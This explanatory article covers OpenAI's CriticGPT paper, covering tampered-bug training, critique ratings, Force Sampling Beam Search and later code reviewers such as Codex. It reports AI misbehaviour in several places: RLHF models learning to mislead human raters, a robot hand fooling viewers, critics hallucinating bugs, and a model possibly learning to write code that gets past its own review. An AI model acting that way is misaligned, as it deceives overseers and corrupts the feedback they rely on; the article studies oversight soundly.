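# OpenAI's CriticGPT and the paper "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs"

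## Why OpenAI built a model to criticise ChatGPT's code

CriticGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in the code ChatGPT writes. Given a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, it writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and comments on the problem in each. OpenAI meant the critiques for the contractors it pays to rate ChatGPT's answers, because they were missing bugs and their ratings are used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the model on 27 June 2024, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how it was built and tested. Both CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models it checks belong to the GPT-4 family.

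### What happens when raters miss errors

The project starts from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that makes a raw language model into an assistant. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the method into three steps. People look at samples of a model's output and give feedback, often by choosing the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict that feedback. Finally they adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning so that its answers score well with the reward model. Written out, this last step looks for the settings of the assistant that maximise the average of

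r̂(x) + λ

where x is an answer the assistant produces, r̂(x) is the reward model's score for it, and λ is a correction term, for instance a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Whether x is correct appears nowhere in the expression. Correctness affects the training only so far as the raters noticed it.

Human raters can often tell which of two programs is better in less time than it would take to write either, and RLHF relies on that. But if a rater overlooks a bug and scores a broken program as if it worked, the reward model learns to do the same, and training makes similar programs more likely. Casper and colleagues recount a case from 2020 in which people judged a robot hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewers instead, because they could not tell the difference on screen.

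Better images might have fixed the problem with the robot hand. Casper and his co-authors think that people judge badly on hard tasks even with all the information and plenty of time, and that this related problem can't be solved within RLHF.

It is harder to say how often language models exploit this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published three months after CriticGPT, gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. The students were wrong 31.3% of the time about programs from the model before RLHF and 45.7% of the time afterwards, although the programs had barely improved. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that roughly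 a third of the programming problems were cut short before reaching the model, and that in a parallel experiment on reading comprehension, the model usually saw too little of the story to know the answer. When they repaired one version of the reading experiment and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour towards the reward model disappeared.

They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people, so the result for code is doubtful but not refuted. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. CriticGPT's premise therefore rests more on that argument than on this experiment.

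Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI output they could not judge well alone. They assume that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding one, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. If so, a contractor who would have missed a bug can still check a claim about a particular line and reject it if it is false. Researchers had proposed more elaborate schemes, such as debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, but had tested these mostly on multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read.

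### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI had already trained models to write critiques two years earlier, on a much easier task. Saunders and colleagues paid labellers to critique short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. They then trained models to imitate those critiques, using supervised learning without reinforcement learning. One critique corrected a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game.

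In the main test, labellers had to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The assisted labellers found about 50% more faults.

A longer list of faults might only mean that people accept whatever a model tells them. To check, the researchers had labellers write summaries containing a subtle flaw and record what it was. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted readers 27%, each give or take about five points. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the critiques were valid, and accepted 71% of those written with assistance and 73% of those written without, so most of the extra faults were real. The CriticGPT project reused the method of planting known errors in what it called tampering, in which contractors insert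 bugs into ChatGPT's code.

However, the models were better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at stating what was wrong with it, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. This matters because an assistant that detects a flaw but doesn't report it doesn't help the person relying on it. OpenAI's blog post on this work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), calls reducing the gap an important priority, particularly for supervising models that might try to mislead people.

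McAleese and colleagues later looked for the same gap in code but could not measure it well. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier was evidently a poor measure of what the critics could find, and the researchers left the question to future work.

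A more basic limitation was that the summaries were easy to evaluate. OpenAI acknowledged that people understand the task well and need only about ten minutes per summary. The experiment showed that critiques help readers who would otherwise be less thorough, but not whether they help readers who find the task too difficult, which is what researchers need to know for scalable oversight.

### Why the next critic worked on code

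McAleese and colleagues call the earlier work on summaries their closest predecessor and say they differ from it by using RLHF, larger models and a harder, more realistic test. They took almost all the questions and answers from OpenAI's own RLHF pipeline and kept only cases where at least half the lines of ChatGPT's response were Python.

CriticGPT is trained with RLHF, which rewards it for writing critiques that contractors rate highly. An impressive but false critique could therefore earn reward, just as an impressive but broken program could. Tampering is partly a defence against this, since a contractor who put a bug into the code knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

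Whether a reported bug exists is a more objective question than whether a chatbot's conversational reply is good, so it is somewhat easier to tell a useful critique of code from a merely plausible one. Criticising code also had an immediate practical use, because people were already asking language models for code, and insecure code can compromise the systems that run it.

The last reason came from OpenAI's longer-term strategy. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company set a goal of building an AI system that could help solve the remaining problems of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. McAleese and his co-authors expected such a system to do a lot of programming, which somebody would have to check.

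### The "/safedir" example

The paper illustrates the critic with a task from a study of programmers, which was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". In that study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related tasks and gave 33 of them an AI assistant. Only 12% of the people with the assistant wrote a secure solution to the "/safedir" task, compared with 29% of those without it.

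Those percentages represent four people in each group, and the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for experience and training. On this task, participants with insecure solutions gave the assistant an average trust score of 4.0, while those with secure solutions gave it 1.5. The sample is tiny, but the ratings fit the worry that people who most need a second opinion are the least likely to look for one.

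ChatGPT's answer to the same task first converts the requested path into an absolute one, which removes any ".." steps. It then uses Python's startswith() to check that the path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and comments that the check is insecure. It names two ways around it, symlinks and directories with similar names, and recommends os.path.commonpath() or a more robust method.

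The criticism is right. The startswith() function compares characters and takes no account of where one directory's name ends. A file in "/safedir_other" has a path that begins with the same eight characters, so it passes. A symlink, which is an entry in one directory that points to a file somewhere else, also passes if it sits inside "/safedir", wherever it leads. The commonpath() function compares whole directory names, which closes only one of the two holes:

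| Requested path | Should the function open it? | With startswith() | With commonpath() |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir_other/secret.txt | No | Opens | Refuses |
| /safedir/link, a symlink to /etc/passwd | No | Opens | Opens |

To block symlinks as well, the program has to work out where the link leads before it compares paths. Perry and colleagues counted a solution as secure only if it blocked both ".." and symlinks, so a contractor who only adopted the function named in the critic's comment would still not have met their standard.

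Experienced programmers make this mistake too. *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a page in the documentation for GitHub's code-scanning tool, describes the same error in Java and gives it a security severity of 9.3. A May 2026 advisory in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes how the Python package pymdownx.snippets reintroduced a startswith() vulnerability after an earlier fix.

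The full critique, which McAleese and colleagues print in an appendix, contains further comments. One is that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although read-only access is generally safer and the task didn't call for writing. Another is that printing an error message could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge in the caption that CriticGPT overstates the severity of these other issues. A contractor who receives the whole critique therefore has to pick out the one serious problem from a list of problems that all sound serious.

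### The announcement

OpenAI's superalignment team built CriticGPT, but the team no longer existed by the time the paper came out. Its co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to Quartz, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team and said other research groups would absorb its work.

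OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) presented CriticGPT as a tool for the company's contractors, whom it calls AI trainers. Its main claim was that people reviewing code with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time, based on other contractors' preferences between their critiques. OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate "CriticGPT-like models" into its RLHF labelling pipeline, which commits it to the general approach but leaves open whether CriticGPT itself would be used.

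OpenAI acknowledged several limits in its post. It had trained CriticGPT on short answers, but supervising future AI agents would require understanding long and complicated tasks. CriticGPT still reported bugs that did not exist, and contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading these reports. The work dealt with errors that a critic can point to in one place, but real mistakes may be spread across many parts of an answer.

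OpenAI also wrote that some tasks may be so complex that even an expert with a model's help cannot evaluate the result correctly. This is the most serious limitation it acknowledged, because such tasks are the reason for pursuing scalable oversight. A critic could be useful for checking short Python programs without helping to solve that problem.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor who co-wrote the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, gave Wired an early and cautiously hopeful assessment of CriticGPT. In the excerpt that MIT News published, he said the approach might lead to big jumps in what individual models can do and might be a "stepping stone" to better human feedback later.

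## How the critic was trained on inserted bugs

To train a reward model for critiques, OpenAI needed people to judge which critiques were good. This is hard when the code comes straight from ChatGPT, because a critique may report a bug in a library the contractor has never used, or miss a bug the contractor hasn't noticed either. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert bugs into the code first, so that they knew about at least one bug before they read any critiques. This also ensured that most critiques concerned code with a severe problem. Many of ChatGPT's ordinary answers have none, so a critic learns little from them.

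### Tampering

The process starts with a question and answer from ChatGPT's data. The researchers keep the largest block of code in the answer and discard the surrounding text. In the paper's example, the task is to write a Python function that makes a list of n lists, and ChatGPT's function, `n_lists`, has one line: `return [[] for _ in range(n)]`. A contractor inserts a bug by changing this line to `return [[]] * n`.

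With n = 3, both versions return a list of three empty lists, so both would pass a test that only counted the lists. If the program then adds 7 to the first inner list, only that list changes in ChatGPT's version, because Python built three separate lists. In the tampered version, Python built one empty list and put three references to it in the outer list, so the 7 appears in all three places.

The contractor then explains the bug as if they had found it in code review. In this case they write that the line creates several references to the same list, so a change to one changes them all.

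Before submitting the bug, the contractor checks that a current critic misses it in at least one of three attempts. In the example, the critic's only comment is that the name n_lists is not very descriptive, so the contractor can submit. If the critic finds the bug in all three attempts, the contractor tries a trickier one.

McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, which is lenient anyway. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each of three independent attempts, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³, so a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still has about a 49% chance of passing. The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. The researchers still found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves. They updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors wrote much of the data to get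 past ChatGPT and much of it to get past an early CriticGPT.

Contractors' edits might look different from ChatGPT's code, so a critic could learn to recognise the edits without understanding the bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tampering, partly as a check on this. Small classifiers could hardly tell tampered code from untouched code, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Larger ones did better, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they were recognising bugs or edits. The critics caught many of the bugs that the largest classifier missed, so they did not seem to depend on the same clues.

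### Rating the critiques

According to OpenAI, the contractor who inserted the bug also compared the critiques, so they could easily tell which ones caught it. They saw three critiques written by models alongside their own description of the bug. The sources were hidden, though contractors could presumably recognise their own writing. They tended to rate their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did, but occasionally preferred a model's critique.

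A single score would hide a lot. One critique might describe a serious bug correctly and also make a false claim, while another makes two trivial points that are both true. Contractors therefore rate each critique on several scales from 1 to 7:

| What the contractor rates | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion (CBI): does it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
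| Comprehensiveness: does it cover every clear and severe problem? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one hallucinated bug? | No | Yes |
| Conciseness | Very wordy | Very concise |
| Overall quality compared with the other critiques | The worst | The best |

The contractors also explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced colleague reviews a random sample of each contractor's tasks (a median of 14%). For the overall rating, they are instructed to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoid nitpicks. The scales for nitpicks and hallucinated bugs only record whether there is at least one, so a critique with five hallucinated bugs can get the same rating on that scale as a critique with one.

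CBI and comprehensiveness differ when the code has a bug that nobody inserted. The paper's diagram seems to contain such a bug by accident. Below n_lists, the function reverse_list returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which drops the last item and leaves the rest in their original order. A critique of both functions could get full marks for CBI by explaining the problem in n_lists, yet miss the serious bug in reverse_list.

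Knowing about one bug makes a critique easier to rate, because the contractor only has to decide whether the critique describes that bug. This rating is called critique-bug inclusion (CBI). McAleese and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On code with inserted bugs, contractors agreed significantly more about CBI than about comprehensiveness, nitpicks or hallucinated bugs.

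The researchers also checked how often two contractors preferred the same critique out of a pair. Agreement was low for poorly rated ChatGPT code with no reference bug and significantly higher for code with an inserted bug and a description of it. But the two groups contained different code, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

### From ratings to a trained critic

The reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings. It is not separately trained to predict whether a critique identifies the known bug (CBI), so the bug affects training only through those rankings. McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on all their critique comparisons and as much ordinary ChatGPT data as their computing budget allowed.

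The researchers then used the reward model's scores to train the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much the model changes at each step. The critic sees the question and the code but not the contractor's description of the bug. After training, the researchers can also use the reward model to search for better critiques with Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS).

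The paper gives the dataset's size in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, rather than in examples. Dividing the total length of the questions by their mean length gives an estimate of about 7,300 tampered examples (798,900 ÷ 109.58) and 5,700 unmodified ones (528,000 ÷ 92.45). The same calculation for model-written critiques gives about three per tampered example and four per unmodified one. That matches a procedure in which the contractor's own description is the fourth critique of tampered code, so the estimate is probably close.

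On this estimate, tampering produced only about 56% of the data, but McAleese and colleagues write that it produced "the large majority" of it. They may have used tampered examples more often during training, or the published totals may leave some data out.

To see whether tampering was worth the effort, McAleese and colleagues trained other critics using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted bugs and detected bugs, which are ChatGPT's own errors that a contractor had already caught. However, the scores came from GPT-4 imitating human ratings, and the paper reports no human ratings for this experiment. A GPT-4 judge might share some weaknesses with critics from the same model family, although those weaknesses would have to be large to produce such a wide gap.

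The researchers suspect that low agreement between contractors led to a worse reward model. The amount of data could also matter, because if the researchers removed the tampered examples without replacing them, the critics had fewer than half as many examples to learn from. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the tampered data helped, but weaker evidence about why it helped.

### Do inserted bugs resemble real ones?

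The main objection to this method is that a critic trained on bugs inserted by people may not be good at finding ChatGPT's mistakes. McAleese and colleagues accept that the two kinds of bug are quite different, so they tested the critic on both.

The inserted bugs come from tampered examples that the researchers kept out of training. The detected bugs come from ordinary ChatGPT ratings in which the rater gave the code a low score and described a clear problem. These are more natural but easier to find. People wrote comprehensive critiques more often for the detected bugs, while the inserted bugs were more severe on average. Neither set includes natural errors that the original rater missed, the kind OpenAI most wanted the critic to find.

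The paper contains some evidence for the objection. Compared with ChatGPT, the critic trained with reinforcement learning alone did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques because they were rare among the inserted bugs.

Still, much of what the critic learned from inserted bugs carried over to detected bugs. The researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on ordinary ChatGPT data, with a training setup closer to CriticGPT's. On detected bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure caught more problems and made fewer false claims than this version.

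McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, since a model's bugs should look more like ChatGPT's usual mistakes. Later work on coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands, suggests that just telling a model to insert a bug is not enough. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to produce bugs in existing software projects. They either told it to introduce a bug, or told it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the cases where an existing test failed.

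Most of the deliberate bugs fell into a few categories, such as errors in stored state and accidental sharing of data between two parts of a program, as in the n_lists bug. The accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that of real bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of the accidental bugs, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones.

The changes that caused the accidental bugs were also unrealistically large. They added a net 416 lines on average and touched about four files, whereas the real bugs in a standard benchmark involved 1.2 files. Sonwane and colleagues were also training models to fix bugs, not to describe them to people. Their approach could still suit a critic, because a model's accidental bugs are its natural errors and a failing test confirms that something is wrong.

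*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) is closer to what McAleese and colleagues proposed, because it trains a model to insert bugs. The model learns from real bug fixes in reverse, turning working code back into broken code. In one variant, one model describes the bug in words, and a second model makes the change without being told that it will break anything. This description could replace the contractor's explanation. However, bugs from the history of software projects may not be the ones ChatGPT tends to produce.

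### Training critics with tests

Several later projects avoid human ratings by running the code. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a critic comments on a program, another model revises the program, and the critic earns a reward if the new version passes all the tests. On a set of competitive programming problems, 7.9% of first attempts were correct. One round of criticism and revision raised this to 11.8%, and three rounds raised it to 15.2%. One round with critiques from the same model before this training raised it to only 8.4%.

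This reward depends on whether a critique helps another model, which isn't quite the same as whether it would help a person. A false comment that happens to lead to a successful rewrite gets the same reward as a correct explanation.

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward for a different purpose, mainly to make the model better at writing code. It turns 20% of the training data into critique tasks. The model writes a critique ending in a verdict of true or false, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right.

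The labels are also imprecise. Some correct programs run out of time on slow tests, so Ruan and colleagues label a program as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests. A program that fails one test in ten because of a real bug therefore counts as correct, and a critic that finds the bug and judges the program incorrect gets no reward.

In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) give the critic more to learn from by training it to predict whether a program will pass, score passing programs above failing ones, and identify the type of failure, such as a timeout or misuse of a library. They train the critic together with the model that writes the code, so the critic keeps training on that model's current mistakes. This avoids the mismatch between inserted and natural bugs. But the type of failure is still less informative than a contractor's explanation of which line is wrong and why.

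A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to difficult problems and had experts mark the errors. For 648 programming problems, they had GPT-4 write an argument for the correct verdict on a proposed solution, and programmers found problems with 323 of these arguments. A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for all 648.

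In the 2026 version of the study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could both recognise that a solution was flawed and name the error. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The other two models did well at both, so the gap between recognising a flaw and naming it varies between models. Researchers can measure this gap if experts have marked the errors, but not from pass or fail results alone.

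A more basic problem with using tests is that McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Cao and He acknowledge that their method needs a test for every training problem, and that tasks such as writing documentation or reorganising code would need some other check. Even when tests exist, they only cover what somebody thought to test. The insecure "/safedir" function would pass any set of tests that didn't include a symlink or a directory with a similar name.

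Tampering can work without tests, as long as someone knows how to make a good answer wrong. Recchia and colleagues used a similar method for 191 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts, most with PhDs, revised many of them to make the errors more likely to fool a non-expert. The approach can therefore extend beyond code, although Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors are somewhat artificial.

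Tampering was sometimes hard even for the experts. In 19 cases the researchers changed the multiple-choice options, most often because the expert could not write a convincing argument for any of the existing wrong answers. Tampering depends on people who understand a task well enough to introduce a subtle error, and such people will be harder to find as tasks become more difficult.

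## Balancing missed bugs against false claims

A critic can catch more bugs by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that longer critiques were more likely to mention a given bug, but also to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. A higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence that a critic understands code better, unless its rate of false claims stays the same or falls.

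"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" compares the trade-off between missed bugs and false claims to the one between precision and recall. For a code critic, precision is the share of its claims that are true, and recall is the share of real bugs it finds. Suppose a program has four bugs, and a critique makes five claims, three of which describe different real bugs. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. If the critic adds five more claims and one of them describes the fourth bug, recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 40%.

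The paper's ratings only approximate these measures. Comprehensiveness and critique-bug inclusion (CBI) stand in for recall. For precision, contractors recorded whether a critique contained at least one nitpick or hallucinated bug. Longer critiques are more likely to contain one, even if their individual claims are no worse. If every claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, 19% of critiques with two claims would contain a false one, and 41% of critiques with five. So some of the measured trade-off comes from rating whole critiques rather than individual claims.

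### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made the critic more concise than ChatGPT, probably in part because the contractors' instructions favoured conciseness. Generating many critiques and picking the best would mostly mean choosing between short ones. Maja Trębacz, one of the paper's authors, designed Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to make the critic go on looking for problems after it would normally have stopped. It works as follows:

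1. The search program adds the quotation marks that open a quoted passage, so the critic has to select part of the code and comment on it. The program samples four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program deletes the marker that ends each text, and also the last paragraph if it quotes no code. It then opens another quotation, which forces the critic to write a further comment.
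4. The program samples four continuations of each surviving critique, scores all eight and again keeps the best two. It repeats this until it has completed four rounds.
5. From all the critiques in all the rounds, the program chooses the one with the highest value of rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights.

In the last step, rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number the researchers set.

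The deletion in step 3 matters because critiques tend to end with a summary. The "/safedir" critique, for example, ends with a statement that the issues must be addressed, and raising a new problem after that would be odd.

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8 more, so the total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. For n samples, k survivors and d rounds, the total is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1]. All 28 are candidates in the final step, so a short critique from the first round can still be chosen if its longer versions are worse.

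An invented example shows what the modifier does. Suppose the search has produced three good candidates, with 2, 4 and 5 highlights, and the reward model gives them 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1:

| LENGTH_MODIFIER | 2 highlights, score 1.0 | 4 highlights, score 0.6 | 5 highlights, score 0.1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 highlights |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4 highlights |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5 highlights |

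The modifier is effectively the drop in score that the researchers will accept for one more highlight. Going from 2 highlights to 4 lowers the score by 0.4, or 0.2 per highlight, so the longer critique ranks higher once the modifier is above 0.2. The fifth highlight lowers the score by another 0.5, so the critique with 5 ranks first only when the modifier is above 0.5. Some critiques never rank first at any setting. For example, one with 3 highlights and a score of 0.7 would need a modifier above 0.3 to outrank the critique with 2 highlights and below 0.1 to outrank the one with 4.

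The bonus rewards highlights whether or not they point to real bugs, so only the reward model's score keeps out false claims. If the reward model gives a hallucinated bug a high score, the search can keep it just as it can keep a real one.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which produced critiques averaging 2, 3, 4 and 5 highlights. Unless they state otherwise, "CriticGPT" in their paper means the trained critic using search at the setting that averages 4 highlights. Most of their main results therefore describe one of several possible settings.

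### What the search achieved on detected bugs

In the researchers' tests on detected bugs, raising the modifier made critiques more comprehensive, but more of them contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs. OpenAI can adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better tradeoff than CriticGPT alone did at any setting tested.

Without the search, the critic's claims were considerably more precise than those of the production version of ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues say this was because reinforcement learning had made the critic more conservative and OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train ChatGPT. The search made up for this by producing longer critiques.

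The second explanation makes production ChatGPT an awkward baseline. A fairer one is the version of ChatGPT that had about as much training as the critic. The critic beat it on both precision and recall, even without the search. The researchers had chosen that version's best snapshot for catching inserted bugs, which should have favoured it. This comparison is better evidence for the value of the critique data because it removes most of the difference in the amount of training.

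The search uses 28 samples where an ordinary critique needs one, so some of CriticGPT's advantage might come from the extra computation. To check, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same search and reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, but the search didn't replace CriticGPT's training, because the critiques never reached high precision and the results covered less of the tradeoff curve. Length may be part of the reason, since ChatGPT's critiques averaged 4 to 7 highlights across the four search settings, and even the shortest setting produced critiques as long as CriticGPT's usual ones.

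The experiment could not show which setting OpenAI should use. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the search can generate critiques "as helpful as possible for RLHF". McAleese and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that they don't know which balance is best for this purpose. To find out, they would have had to run a complete round of data collection for each setting. Contractors would rate ChatGPT's answers with the help of critiques generated at that setting, and OpenAI would train a new assistant on the ratings and compare the code that each assistant wrote. The researchers call this "prohibitively expensive".

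A missed bug leads training to reward a broken program, while a false claim that a contractor believes leads it to penalise a working one. Which does more harm is hard to guess without the experiment, because it depends on how often contractors believe false claims and whether those claims are random or recur for the same kind of correct code.

### OpenAI's Codex code reviewer

OpenAI later faced the same choice in a commercial product. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent, to comment on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was meant for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

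They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the loss the developer avoids if the comment is right, C_human verification is the effort of checking it, and C_false alarm is the additional harm if it is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a bug would take the developer 120 minutes to deal with later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 24 − 10 − 16 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even probability is about 21%.

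A correct comment can also waste time. If fixing a typo saves only 5 minutes, a comment that is 95% certain to be right loses about 6 minutes on average. But if catching a bug would save 40 hours, a comment is worth making if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. The formula therefore doesn't favour precision in itself, and a reviewer for a bank's payment system should probably tolerate many more false alarms than one for a research notebook.

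Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for higher precision because developers stop using tools that are slow or noisy. False alarms do more than waste time, because a developer who ignores the reviewer after a run of them also misses its correct comments. According to OpenAI's product documentation, Codex flags only problems labeled P0 or P1 in priority on GitHub.

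Teams can adjust this by writing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. OpenAI's documentation gives the example "Treat typos in docs as P1". Such instructions serve a similar purpose to FSBS's length modifier. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) explained that GPT-5 has high recall and low precision when asked for every possible issue, but low recall and high precision when asked only for serious bugs.

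Instructions like these only trade precision against recall. To improve both, OpenAI gave the reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run programs. Most earlier tools saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. If a change makes a function return seconds instead of milliseconds, the changed lines may look correct, while code in another file that still expects milliseconds now waits only a thousandth of the intended time. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can find that code, and running programs lets it test a suspicion before reporting it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had both, and dedicated training improved the results further.

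Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training a model to write code, which should catch as many errors as possible. A false alarm from these checks doesn't interrupt a developer and only lowers the reward for one of many attempts. The checks can also use extra information about the task, so they depend less on guesses about what the programmer wanted. However, a model trained with an oversensitive checker may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. The team therefore trains the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

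CriticGPT falls somewhere between the two cases, so this distinction doesn't settle the right balance for it. Its critiques affect training, where missed bugs do lasting harm, but they reach it through contractors, who have to spend time on every claim and may believe the false ones.

Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for comments on pull requests that Codex wrote entirely and 53% for those that people wrote. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the gap deserves some attention because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex pull requests. A model may have trouble detecting the kinds of mistakes it makes, or could learn to write code that gets past its own review. People who delegate a change to Codex may also be less inclined to revise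 it.

A second test supports the same conclusion. The team collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation the new reviewer could use. Even with little computation, the new reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. But it consistently found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Like the detected bugs used to test CriticGPT, this test is limited because it includes only problems that somebody had already noticed.

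Favoring precision also makes a clean review less informative, because a reviewer that withholds doubtful findings will leave some real bugs unreported. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, so even a low rate of missed bugs would add up.

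### Review agents in open-source projects

Independent researchers have since measured how developers respond to review agents in public projects. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and checked whether developers adopted the code that reviewers suggested. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers marked agents' comments as resolved, using 54,713 comments from 341 Python projects. Their results look very different, but so do their definitions of success:

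| Source | Reviewer | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex at OpenAI | The author changes the code in response | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 54.8% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 67.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 72.9% |
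| Zhong and colleagues | AI agents | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | People | The merged code is closer to the suggestion than to the original | 56.5% |

The two figures for Codex are close, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's own number, though a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. The 16.6% figure is stricter, because a comment may not count if the developer agrees that there is a bug but fixes it differently. Zhong and colleagues did not include Codex among the seven agents they analysed separately.

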